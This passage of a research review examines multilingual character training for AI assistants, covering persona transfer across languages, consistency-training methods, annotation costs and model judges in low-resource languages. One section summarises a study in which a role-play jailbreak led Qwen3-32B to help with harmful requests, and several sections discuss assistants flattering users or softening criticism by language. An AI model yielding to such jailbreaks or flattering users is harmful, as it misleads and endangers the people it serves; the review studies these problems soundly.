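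Reply lengths are more informative. Before training, the model's replies averaged more than 18 words, and afterwards they averaged fewer than six in every language. Keeping replies short is simpler than asking a good question, which may be why it carried over so evenly. The short replies also made the model sound cold. For example, it replied "Who and what?" to a user who said they felt like a burden to everyone.

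### The right direction but the wrong amount

Experiments on Qwen3-32B by Yoo and colleagues suggest how transfer could partly succeed, though they didn't train a trait. They used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, that told the model to play a harmful character. Across nine languages, the model clearly helped with 51.1% of the harmful requests. The share fell to 22.9% when the researchers pushed the model's activations strongly towards the Assistant, and at that strength the English direction worked about as well as each language's own. When they pushed the other way, the language's own direction raised harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one did.

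The right strength of the push differed between languages. A related method, activation capping, raises a model's activations to a threshold on the line towards the Assistant whenever they fall below it. With a threshold set in English, the default assistant stayed above it in English but fell below it in all 30 other languages, furthest in low-resource ones. Using that threshold would therefore alter ordinary answers in the other 30 languages while leaving English answers unchanged.

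English character training could have a similar result. It might make the assistant's criticism more candid in both English and Hindi, but still too soft in Hindi because it started softer there. To catch this, a developer has to measure how candid the assistant is in each language after training, as well as how much it changed.

### English only, translation, or answers written in the language

A developer can run character training in English and rely on transfer, translate the English training pairs, or have the models answer in each language.

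Training only in English costs the least. The results on political opinions suggest that it may be enough to make the assistant candid in other languages, at least in ones like German and French, but they give no reason to expect its kindness to carry over to Hindi.

Translating the pairs gives every language the same criticism of the same chapter. The developer could also give the translator the constitution and ask it to preserve the character. *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition* (2026), a study of personality in people's writing, suggests that this kind of information helps. Researchers had a language model translate English texts and tested how well a program could recognise the writer's traits. On a measure where guessing gives 50%, the program scored 57.5% with plain translation into French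 and 61.5% when the translating model knew the writer's traits, compared with 72.9% for English. This is only indirect evidence about an assistant's manner, because the study is about human personality and a translator that knows the traits may exaggerate them.

Translation has another drawback specific to this procedure, which uses DPO to train the student away from the default habits shown in the rejected answers. Translated rejected answers show the student's habits in English, which may differ from its habits in the target language. If the student is vague in English but flatters people in Hindi, a translated pair would train it against vagueness and do little to reduce the flattery.

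When both models answer a Hindi prompt in Hindi, the pair contrasts the intended character with the student's real Hindi habits. This is the most direct way to work on a persona gap, provided the teacher shows the right character in Hindi. The teacher has to write in Hindi, because a model that answers in English while pretending to be a Hindi speaker is a poor substitute, as Won and Hu found for advice in general. They also tried two other wordings of the instruction, describing someone who "grew up using" or "currently" uses the language. With every wording, the model recommended confrontation more often than when it answered in the language itself.

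A developer who generates varied prompts for each language also needs to keep the character separate from the user's style. Doan and colleagues trained a model to adapt to its users. Across 12 simulated users, it scored 0.325 for variety of style, compared with 0.227 for a model trained on the original conversations. The content of the two models' answers was equally stable.

No published study seems to compare these three options for character. A useful comparison would train three copies of a model on the same constitution, each with a different kind of data, and have native speakers judge their answers.

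### Fading outside chat

Even in English, a trained character can weaken when the model does a different kind of task. Other researchers later repeated the test of recognising ten of the personas from ordinary chat answers, using the models that Maiya and colleagues had released. The classifier got F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. When the same models worked as agents, which carry out a task in several steps with software tools, the classifier's scores on the emails they wrote along the way fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

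Character training still had an effect there. The untrained models scored close to the 0.09 expected from guessing, while the models with only the DPO stage scored 0.18 to 0.26. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the classifier was trained on chat answers and could miss sarcasm that takes a different form in an email. An assistant writing on someone's behalf may also be right to keep its own jokes out of the message.

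The result still suggests a risk for multilingual training. The models had learned their characters from English chat, and much of what the classifier recognised disappeared when only the type of text changed. Changing the language could weaken a character in a similar way. An agent that writes emails in Hindi would face both changes at once, and testing it in English chat would not show the effect of either.

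### Side effects of training a trait

Training one trait can also change others. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 conference paper, scored each character-trained model against its own constitution and those written for the other models. Most of the models acquired the intended values, but training also changed values it wasn't meant to change. The researchers found that instructions in the prompt had different effects from training, and they explored combining the two to reduce harmful behaviour.

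The results of Maiya and colleagues contain a possible example. They report that only the misaligned persona noticeably reduced the models' abilities. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing constitution and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are only about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. This is strange because the flourishing assistant is supposed to tell people the truth even when it's hard to hear. With the flourishing constitution, Llama's score fell by only 3.0 points and Gemma's barely changed, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

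Personality vectors show one reason for side effects. The ten vectors that Sun and colleagues made all pointed in partly similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.3, because each contained general changes to the model's way of talking as well as its own trait. When the researchers added a single vector, its strength correlated with the resulting personality score at more than 0.9. When they added vectors for all five traits together, the average correlation dropped to about 0.58. Randomly removing part of each vector raised it to 0.65.

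Subtracting a vector worked even less well. Removing the vector for low openness should make a model more open, but its openness score fell from 4.24 to 3.44. The scores for the other four traits fell in the same way. The models also began to add disclaimers that they had no feelings, so subtraction had apparently damaged their ability to hold a natural conversation.

These experiments were mostly in English, and side effects could differ between languages even if the intended trait carries over evenly. For example, training for candour might reduce an assistant's warmth in Hindi but not in English, because its training data has fewer Hindi examples of criticism that is both frank and kind. A developer who measured only candour would miss the loss of warmth.

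### What developers have published

Developers have published little about the languages they use for character training. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public document that lists the behaviour it wants, but Maiya and colleagues note that companies haven't fully disclosed how they do such training. Meta reports the multilingual share of Llama 3's instruction and preference data but doesn't separate out any data meant to shape character.

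Anthropic has said more about character training than most developers. It says it trained each Claude model's character slightly differently, which probably helps explain why Opus 4.7 is more cautious than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes core values such as warmth, caution and honesty but "doesn't specify how these should vary across languages". Anthropic gives no breakdown of the languages in its character training, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude learned to give criticism from English examples alone.

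Anthropic suggests changing the character training or the system prompt and then using its value scales to check whether Claude's values move as intended. If it made such a change using only English data and reported the results for each of its 20 languages, the experiment would show how far character training carries over in a model that people actually use.

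## What should stay the same across languages, and training for consistency

A developer who wants to remove a persona gap between Hindi and Russian has to decide what the two versions of the assistant should have in common. The assistant could give the same answers in both languages, so that a reply in Hindi reads like a good translation of the reply in Russian. It could instead keep the same values but express them as a considerate speaker of each language would. The developer could also fit the assistant's values to each community, as *PLURAL* did when it trained a separate model for each of five countries. This choice determines which differences count as persona gaps.

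### Three requests

Three requests show where the targets differ. In the first, someone asks for feedback on a business plan with an unrealistic sales forecast, once in Hindi and once in Russian. In the second, an eldest child has a job offer abroad, but their ageing parents need support and the younger siblings can't manage alone. In the third, a traveller writes that they want to see Sydney because they think it is Australia's capital.

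| Target | Business plan | Job offer abroad | Australia's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Both reviews criticise the forecast equally bluntly | Both users get the same advice | Both users learn that it is Canberra |
| Same values in fitting manners | Both reviews criticise the forecast, perhaps more gently in one language | Both replies take the parents' needs and the user's hopes seriously, but practical suggestions may differ | Both users learn that it is Canberra, perhaps in softer words in one language |
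| Values fitted to each community | One review may put encouragement ahead of criticism | One reply may give family duty more weight | Both users learn that it is Canberra |

All three targets require the factual correction. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025), a study of multilingual question answering, counts two answers as contradictory only if no context makes both true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" contradict each other, so one of them is wrong in every language. But some plain facts depend on place. If a user asks for the emergency number without saying where they are, 911 and 112 can both be right.

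When reviewing the business plan, the assistant shouldn't have to be equally blunt in every language, since the same words may sound frank in one and insulting in another. But it also shouldn't change its values to fit each community. Even if most Hindi speakers preferred encouragement, a person who borrowed money after reading a review that left out the forecast would still be worse off.

The family question is harder because people disagree about the values themselves. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put this dilemma and nine others to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Across all ten dilemmas and three models, the average was 4.23 in English, 4.02 in Russian and 3.15 in Hindi. Adding "I am from India" to the English question lowered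 the average to 3.05. Saying the user was from India therefore changed the advice about as much as writing in Hindi did, whereas Won and Hu found that role-playing a native speaker had less effect than the language did.

The study is small, and its scoring instructions named the user's country, which alone could have lowered the Indian scores. When the country was stated in both cases, writing in the local language moved Claude's advice about 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini's about 0.14 points towards individualism. These opposite shifts don't seem to reflect a considered view of what the users need.

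### The argument for a fixed core

The argument for keeping a core of values the same everywhere rests on equal service, predictability and safety testing.

Equal service means that people who bring the same problem should get equally honest and careful help. A Hindi speaker whose review omits the forecast gets worse help than a Russian speaker whose review mentions it. But equal service sometimes requires different answers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a health chatbot for Indian women that lost marks on a standard benchmark partly because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. An assistant's concern for a woman's health is part of the fixed core, but the fish it recommends can differ between Mumbai and Boston.

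Predictability, meaning the same verdict in either language, matters most to families and companies that use both. Most people may use only one language and want an assistant that meets the expectations they already have, which is a plausible reason to let tone vary by language. It is a weaker reason to let candour vary, because users can't adjust their expectations to criticism they never see.

One premise is that checks done in one language should hold in others. If a developer tests for dishonesty mainly in English, the results are informative about the assistant's behaviour in Hindi only if it acts on the same values in both languages. *MPO* (2025), a method for multilingual safety training, transfers safety behaviour from a model's dominant language to its other languages, on the grounds that safety guidelines are universal. It leaves values that differ between cultures to future work.

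The developer can find out whether the assistant's core character stays the same across languages only by testing it in each one. Comparing final answers may not be enough. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that a model can give the same answer in two languages but support it with different claims. For example, an assistant might call a business plan risky in both Russian and Hindi, but blame the forecast in Russian and the competition in Hindi. If the forecast is the real problem, the Hindi speaker would then fix the wrong thing.

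### The argument for variation

People who favour variation start from differences in conversational norms. Blunt comments on a wedding speech, for example, could be insulting in Japanese. Supporters of a fixed core can accept such differences, because they justify making a review gentler in Hindi but not leaving out the forecast. But manner and values are sometimes hard to separate. Whether to tell someone, unasked, that their parents may be struggling is partly a question of tact and partly one of family duty.

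The other premise is that an English default is itself a cultural choice. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages. The answers vary by country, as with the legal drinking age, but the questions didn't name one. In languages other than English, about 50% of responses contained the American answer, although it matches the local answer only 26% of the time. Instruction-tuned models favoured American answers more than the same models did before tuning. The questions test facts rather than values, but the results suggest that leaving an English-trained assistant as it is isn't a neutral choice.

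Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern for values. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the users' countries. The comparison is rough because it matches the advice about ageing parents with a survey question on obedience.

A developer could write one core set of values together with people from many countries, so each language doesn't necessarily need its own. Adapting to communities also introduces errors. Jeripity Venkata found that the models gave users from Japan more group-oriented advice than Japanese survey answers would predict, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype.

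Someone also has to decide what a community's values are. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, using dilemmas based on reports in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The party promotes these twelve as "core socialist values", and a Chinese speaker in Taipei or Singapore may have other priorities. Language was again a poor guide to values, as Mistral 7B, one of the four models, supported these least when questioned in Chinese. Steering directions computed from Chinese answers also increased support for the values in five other languages, which suggests that training meant for one community could affect others.

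These arguments support keeping traits such as honesty and care the same in every language, while adapting how the assistant expresses them to suit each one. They don't settle how much weight the assistant should give to family duty.

Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation in Claude's values is desirable, or what kinds of variation users want. It suggests interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, then checking whether their answers relate to the values Claude expresses.

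Professionals disagree about whether models should answer even medical questions the same way in every language or adapt to the culture. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The survey covered medical answers, not an assistant's character, and didn't include patients. Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which approach serves users better. When language models simulated the respondents, they overestimated support for consistency among the medical and technical groups, so simulated respondents can't replace such a survey.

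### Training on the answer most languages give

Some researchers train models for consistency directly. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, start from a case where consistency is clearly better. The system prompt describes the user as British, and the user asks a general question about literature. The model answers with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The user is the same person in both conversations, so the language has overridden the information in the prompt.

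To measure how often this happens, they treat eight languages like eight judges answering the same multiple-choice questions, and calculate a version of Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa_S=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of language pairs that give the same answer, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model picks each option overall.

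The new part is that each unusable answer counts as its own category, so it never agrees with any other answer. Suppose the model chooses Shakespeare in five languages and Cervantes in two, and gives an unusable answer in one. Eleven of the 28 language pairs agree, so $P_o$ is 0.39. If the whole test looked like this and chance agreement were 0.25, $\kappa_S$ would be 0.19. Leaving out the unusable answer would raise the score to 0.37, although the model would be no more consistent.

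In the C-3PO training method, the model answers each question in all eight languages. Its most common answer becomes the target if it appears in at least two languages and there is no tie, so nobody has to decide which answer is correct. DPO then trains the model to prefer the target in every language. If the model gave a different valid answer in a language, that answer becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the program picks another option at random.

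| Model | Agreement ($\kappa_S$), before → after | Answers that fit the user's stated country | Accuracy on everyday life in the eight countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

Agreement rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on questions that didn't state a nationality, which is not the British user's situation. When the prompt did state one, the average gain was about 0.09 for Qwen and 0.05 for the other two models. The difference matters because Resck and colleagues think adapting to the language is often appropriate when the user's identity is unknown.

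Agreement across languages also doesn't guarantee that the answer suits the user, since a model could give a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language. After training, Llama's answers agreed more across languages but fitted the user's stated country less often, and the model lost knowledge of everyday life in those countries. A variant that accounts for the model's confidence in each language recovered most of both losses, bringing fit to the user's country back to 48.2% and everyday knowledge back to 67.9%.

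The training also raised agreement on questions without answer options in 29 of 30 comparisons, 12 of them statistically significant. Resck and colleagues warn that someone could use the same procedure to impose one culture's answers by replacing the vote with their own target. They recommend such training only where a stated identity makes clear which culture the answer should reflect.

### Training on parallel text without human labels

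Voting works poorly when a model is close to guessing in several of the languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method that uses the model's probabilities instead of a vote. In their talk, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in English but Sydney in Swahili.

They define consistency by comparing two routes to a Swahili answer. On the direct route, the model answers the Swahili question in Swahili. On the round trip, a translator puts the question into English, the model answers in English, and the translator puts the answer back into Swahili. The model is consistent if both routes give each answer about the same probability, after allowing for one route being less decisive overall. The training target combines the two:

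$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\cdot\rho_{\text{trip}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\rho_{\text{trip}}$ is the probability from the round trip, and $\beta$ controls how much the round trip counts. The $\propto$ means we rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 90% in English and 40% in Swahili, and gives Sydney the rest. With $\beta$ at 1, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for Canberra and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for Sydney. After rescaling, the target is 86% for Canberra in both languages. English has more influence because the model is more confident in its English answer. The method needs the same questions and possible answers in both languages, but it doesn't need humans to label which answers are correct.

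Liu and colleagues tested nine models on datasets covering 26 languages in total. On exam questions in 12 languages, the consistency score rose from 68.6 to 79.2 for Qwen 2.5 14B and from 60.9 to 70.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier voting method raised these scores by only 4.2 and 3.0 points. Average accuracy in languages other than English also rose, by 9.6 points for Qwen and 7.6 for Llama.

The developer can also choose which language should change more. With equal weights for English and Swahili, English accuracy fell by 4.8 points. When the researchers set the weights to protect English, the model changed 54% of its Swahili answers and 19% of its English ones, and Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points.

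All these tests used questions with correct answers, on general knowledge, common sense and, in a small extension, mathematics, and none measured character. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) converts a model's answers into a common form, such as a number, then rewards the model for matching either its English answers or the pooled answers of all languages. A review of a business plan has no such form, so a developer would first have to decide which parts to compare.

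### Losing local knowledge

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured what a model can lose when training aligns its languages. They applied four alignment methods to Gemma 3 12B and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One test used questions, mostly from academic subjects, whose answers are the same everywhere. The other used questions about everyday life that didn't name a country, so the model had to infer that a question in Greek was probably about Greece.

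| Method | Universal questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Pushing activations towards English as the model answers | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Instruction tuning on translated examples | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Preference training on parallel English and translated answers | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Training the middle layers to represent translations alike | 61.2% | 45.0% |

Every method improved the universal answers but worsened the local ones. For the two methods with the largest gains, the losses on local answers were greater than the gains on universal ones. Ordinary instruction tuning on translated data caused only small losses, but it too made American and British answers more common in other languages.

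As a remedy, the researchers propose "surgical steering", which changes the model's activations at two layers as it answers. At layer 20 of 48, it pushes them towards English to help with universal knowledge. At layer 28, it pushes them in a direction computed from the difference between questions that name a country and the same questions without the country. In the model with preference training, this raised local accuracy from 44.3% to 50.9%, so the training had suppressed some local knowledge without deleting it. But the same steering raised the original model to 55.4%, which suggests that steering did not recover all of the loss.

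Like Han and colleagues, Resck and colleagues took their everyday questions from the BLEnD benchmark and removed the country names, but the two groups judge the results in opposite ways. If a model names different sports in Greek and Korean when asked which sport is most popular, Resck and colleagues count this as inconsistency, while Han and colleagues count it as success if the answers fit Greece and South Korea. Which view is right depends on who is asking and what they want to know, and neither can be determined from the difference between the answers.

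### The same risk for character

Training for consistency could damage an assistant's character in the same way, because it treats every difference between languages as an error. The Hindi review lacks the Russian one's criticism and is phrased more politely, and the training would reduce both differences. Knowing how a Hindi reader will take an indirect remark is also local knowledge, and a model could lose it just as Gemma lost facts about everyday life.

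Training for consistency could also make the assistant settle on the worse habit in every language. Suppose that it criticises the forecast in 90% of its English reviews and 5% of its Hindi ones, and that its only options are to include the criticism or omit it. With equal weights, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives a target of criticising the forecast in 32% of reviews in both languages. Reviews would become somewhat franker in Hindi but far more flattering in English. The method works for facts partly because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, which Liu and colleagues confirmed for Qwen 2.5 14B. It may not work for flattery, because a model can be completely confident while flattering someone.

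A vote has a similar problem. If the assistant softened its criticism in 12 of 20 languages, under C-3PO's rule it would be trained to soften it in the other eight. Protecting English would keep the English reviews frank, but it would also pull advice about ageing parents in other languages towards what the assistant recommends in English. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures. Nobody has yet tried these methods on character, so the size of the risk is unknown.

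A developer who wants an assistant to keep the same values but adapt its manners to each language could train for consistency only in the parts that should stay fixed. If the assistant writes reviews, for example, a model could list the flaws each review mentions and its overall verdict. Preference training could then favour reviews that cover what the constitution requires, while speakers of each language judge the wording. The target would come from the constitution rather than from what the assistant says in English or in most languages.

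To check whether the training does harm, the developer could adapt Han and colleagues' two tests. The first would measure what should match across languages, such as whether the review criticises the forecast. In the second, Hindi and Russian readers would judge whether the criticism sounded considerate in their own language. If the first score rose and the second fell, the training would have made the assistant more consistent but less considerate.

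## What it costs to cover many languages, and where quality fails

It takes a few days to ask Hindi and Russian readers whether a review sounds considerate, but an assistant that serves 30 languages needs examples and readers in each one. Developers rarely publish what this costs, though pay rates and translation prices from other projects allow a rough estimate.

### A budget for 30 languages

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 preference pairs about character in each of 30 languages, or 150,000 in all. Each pair has a 100-word request and two 200-word answers. Answers in the multilingual part of NVIDIA's dataset average 1,157 characters, or about 200 words, but Wang and colleagues gave their judges much more conversation to read before each answer. The developer could get the pairs in three ways.

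1. A model translates existing English pairs. In *TransLaw* (2025), a study of Hong Kong court judgments, GPT-4o translated 11,585 words for about $0.39.
2. A person also corrects each translation. The same study puts the standard rate for editing at about $0.04 a word.
3. Speakers write and judge the pairs. One person spends 30 minutes writing a request and the preferred answer, and the model in training supplies the rejected one. Three other people then spend 4 minutes each comparing the two. Everyone earns $18 an hour, as the annotators did for *CARE* and for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages.

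The 4-minute figure comes from *MRMR* (2025), a set of expert-level questions whose validators spent that long on each one. The 30-minute figure is a guess.

| Method | One pair | 5,000 pairs in one language | 150,000 pairs in 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | $0.02 | $84 | $2,500 |
| Machine translation with human correction | $20.02 | $100,000 | $3.0 million |
| Native writing and judging | $12.60 | $63,000 | $1.9 million |

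The totals leave out recruiting, training and managing people, so a real project would cost more.

Computing costs barely matter. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) used a more expensive method, which shows the model 250 sample translations each time. The method cost $2–3 per 997 sentences for most low-resource languages in Latin script and up to $12 for rarer scripts. If sentences average 20 words, even the $12 rate would bring the first total to only about $45,000.

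Correction costs more than native writing mainly because the editor charges a professional per-word rate and works through both answers, while the writer earns a student's wage and writes only one. If a student on $18 an hour could correct a pair in 30 minutes, the total would fall to about $1.35 million. But the corrected pairs would still have the English judge's labels, and having three speakers check each label would add $540,000.

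The hourly wage affects the cost of native data most. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), which compared news stories in four languages, set its pay in line with Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour. Meta's supplier paid up to $90 an hour. The next table changes only the wage and keeps the work at 42 minutes per pair.

| Hourly pay | Who paid it | 150,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.12 | *CrossNews-UA* | $118,000 |
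| $7 | *MRMR* | $735,000 |
| $18 | *CARE* and *SEA-SafeguardBench* | $1.9 million |
| $28–90 | Meta's supplier | $2.9–9.5 million |

The highest total is 80 times the lowest. By comparison, halving the writing time would save only a little over a third.

Professional translation from scratch is harder to price. At $0.12 a word, the minimum that *TransLaw* attributes to the American Translators Association, the 150,000 pairs would cost $9 million. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025) estimated that translating 136,656 words into French would cost about €50,000, or €0.37 a word, even though French has plenty of translators. The researchers corrected machine translations instead and saved their budget for France's regional languages.

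### Too few speakers, and speakers who disagree

A developer may have the money to cover a language but still not find enough people to do the work. Agarwal and colleagues could not recruit enough evaluators for *PLURAL* in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. *SEA-SafeguardBench* had 50 annotators, including 15 Thai speakers but only three Filipino speakers. All 50 were university students who had passed an English test.

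Requiring translators to know English also shrinks the pool of candidates. For *Omnilingual MT* (2026), professionals translated into 109 languages and could choose among eight source languages, including French, Hindi and Swahili. To use a translator who works from Swahili, a developer whose preference pairs exist only in English would first have to translate them into Swahili, and both translations would have to preserve the assistant's tone.

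Projects with small budgets tend to translate short texts. *SMOL* (2025), which covers 115 under-represented languages, explains that translating single words is the cheapest way to improve machine translation at first, but the gains soon run out. Sentences and whole documents teach a model more, though they also repeat more of what it has already learned. Character data has to start with these longer, more expensive texts, because a single word has no tone and a single sentence has little.

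Speakers also disagree with each other. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, rated 100 texts for grammar, coherence and correct language. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.69 and 0.77, just above the usual minimum of 0.667. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), three professional linguists rated how much of an English sentence's meaning survived translation into another language and back. Alpha was only 0.69, although all three were native English speakers and often had a note explaining which meaning to look for. The linguists would probably agree less about whether an answer sounds kind.

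The high agreement in *M-RewardBench* came partly from revision. At first, native speakers agreed with the English labels on 80% of items in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 87% in Indonesian. After filtering and corrections, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Gureja and colleagues attributed most disagreements to annotation errors, such as preferring a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. That is reasonable for a safety test with a fixed aim, but in character data the same choice may show that readers of that language expect a less cautious assistant. A developer would want to know this before overruling them.

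### What translation loses in smaller languages

Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS tested 53 models on translating sentences into 29 languages and back. Three small models scored how much of the meaning remained, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder half of the sentences, the average score was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. A score of 0.29 is about 2.2 on the original five-point scale, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

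The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Maltese scored about 0.74, much higher than its tiny share would predict. The researchers suggest that its official status in the European Union has given models good translations to learn from. A small language can therefore do well, but only if someone has paid for the text.

Models lost implied meaning more often than plain facts. In one illustration, a speaker's hint that a colleague may have misrepresented some figures is lost when the sentence comes back as "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match." A tactful assistant relies on such hints when it criticises someone's work, so a translated example could keep the politeness and lose the criticism. The scores also don't reflect most damage to tone, because the judges were instructed to ignore differences in style and register.

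### Reward models and model judges outside English

The developer could replace the three human judges in the budget with a model. In 2024, Gureja and colleagues found that all the reward models they tested did worse on average in 23 other languages than in English. Language models prompted to act as judges scored 3% lower on average. Models trained to score answers, or trained with DPO, scored more than 8% lower on average and over 13% lower at worst. Among the ten best models, scores fell by an average of 6.2 points in ordinary chat and 2.3 in reasoning. Chat is closer to character because it leaves more room for differences in manner. Better translations of the test raised scores by 1 to 3 points, so translation quality caused some of the loss.

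GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 test, chose the labelled answer 83.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that the newer reward model they used in *CroCo* outperforms the models from that test. However, none of the test's 23 languages counts as low-resource, according to *Lost in Translation*, a 2026 test of judges that handle images as well as text (not the stereotype study of the same name), so it added Bengali and Kazakh.

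A judge that reliably picks the better of two answers can still score answers on a different scale in each language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges and reward models the same requests and answers in 23 languages. Average scores on a five-point scale differed by up to about half a point between languages, and languages with less web text tended to score higher. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom. With one threshold for all languages, one reward model accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although it picked the better of two answers 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

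The researchers describe the test as professionally translated, but Gureja and colleagues translated it with Google Translate and then filtered the results. The content was therefore not exactly the same across languages, though translation errors would more likely lower a score than raise it.

If a judge's scores are shifted equally for every answer in a language, the shift cancels out in DPO and RLOO, but not when a developer measures a persona gap between languages. For example, if an assistant deserves 3.5 for candour in English and 3.0 in Hindi, a judge that adds half a point in Hindi would hide the gap. Hindi and Arabic were also the warmest languages in Anthropic's study, which used a Claude model to label values. This may be a coincidence, since the labels recorded which values were present rather than how good an answer was, but it is a good reason to have Hindi and Arabic speakers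 check the labels.

Verdicts on correctness also vary between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge correct answers in 25 languages, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one. Agreement between languages had an average Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3, but kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and got a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, verdicts in two languages would agree about 95% of the time by chance, and the kappa implies that they agreed about 96% of the time. Some results were less consistent. GPT-4o's figures for mathematics imply that its verdicts in two languages differed about one time in five.

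Taking a vote across languages doesn't reliably improve a judge's accuracy. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), it raised accuracy by about one point on four tests and lowered it by about 10 and 17 points on the other two.

A developer also cannot apply the same correction to a model's scores in every language. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring, native speakers and GPT-5.2 scored 100 samples across ten African languages. The speakers usually gave higher scores, but the difference was larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in languages such as Amharic and Somali. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results, since a model may be more lenient in Yoruba than in English and still be stricter than Yoruba speakers.

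Researchers seldom check any of this. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention model judges, but only 33 that focused on multiple languages or low-resource languages. Many of those relied on a single judge.

### Traits that were harder to recognise in Hindi and Bengali

An easy way to localise a character is to keep its English description and change only the character's nationality and the language it speaks. Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested this with simulated patients in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*. They took 12 English descriptions of people with different levels of depression and made American, Chinese, Indian and Bangladeshi versions, who spoke English, Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali respectively.

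GPT-4o-mini played a therapist and interviewed every patient in the patient's language. Five models then read the interviews of two patients at a time, without the descriptions, and decided which patient was more depressed. There were 66 comparisons in each language. The table shows how often each judge was right, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
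|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 80.3% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.4% | 45.5% |

The three small models did much worse in Hindi and Bengali, and their mistakes were more serious. All of DeepSeek-R1-8B's mistakes in English involved two patients in the same severity category, but only 23% of its mistakes in Bengali did.

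Xu and Abdullah can't tell whether the errors came from weak interviews or weak judging, and they had no human judges. But GPT-4o-mini was right 92.4% of the time on the same Bengali interviews that Llama judged poorly, so most of the signs of depression must have been there. The Hindi results are less clear, because every judge's accuracy fell by at least seven percentage points. GPT-4o-mini made only five more mistakes in 66 comparisons, which could be chance.

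The trait here is the severity of a simulated patient's depression rather than an assistant's character, but the shortcut is the same as giving a teacher model an English constitution and telling it to answer in Bengali. A developer who then used a small model to check the answers might conclude that they had lost their candour when the small model had simply misjudged them.

### Why transfer falls short for Luxembourgish

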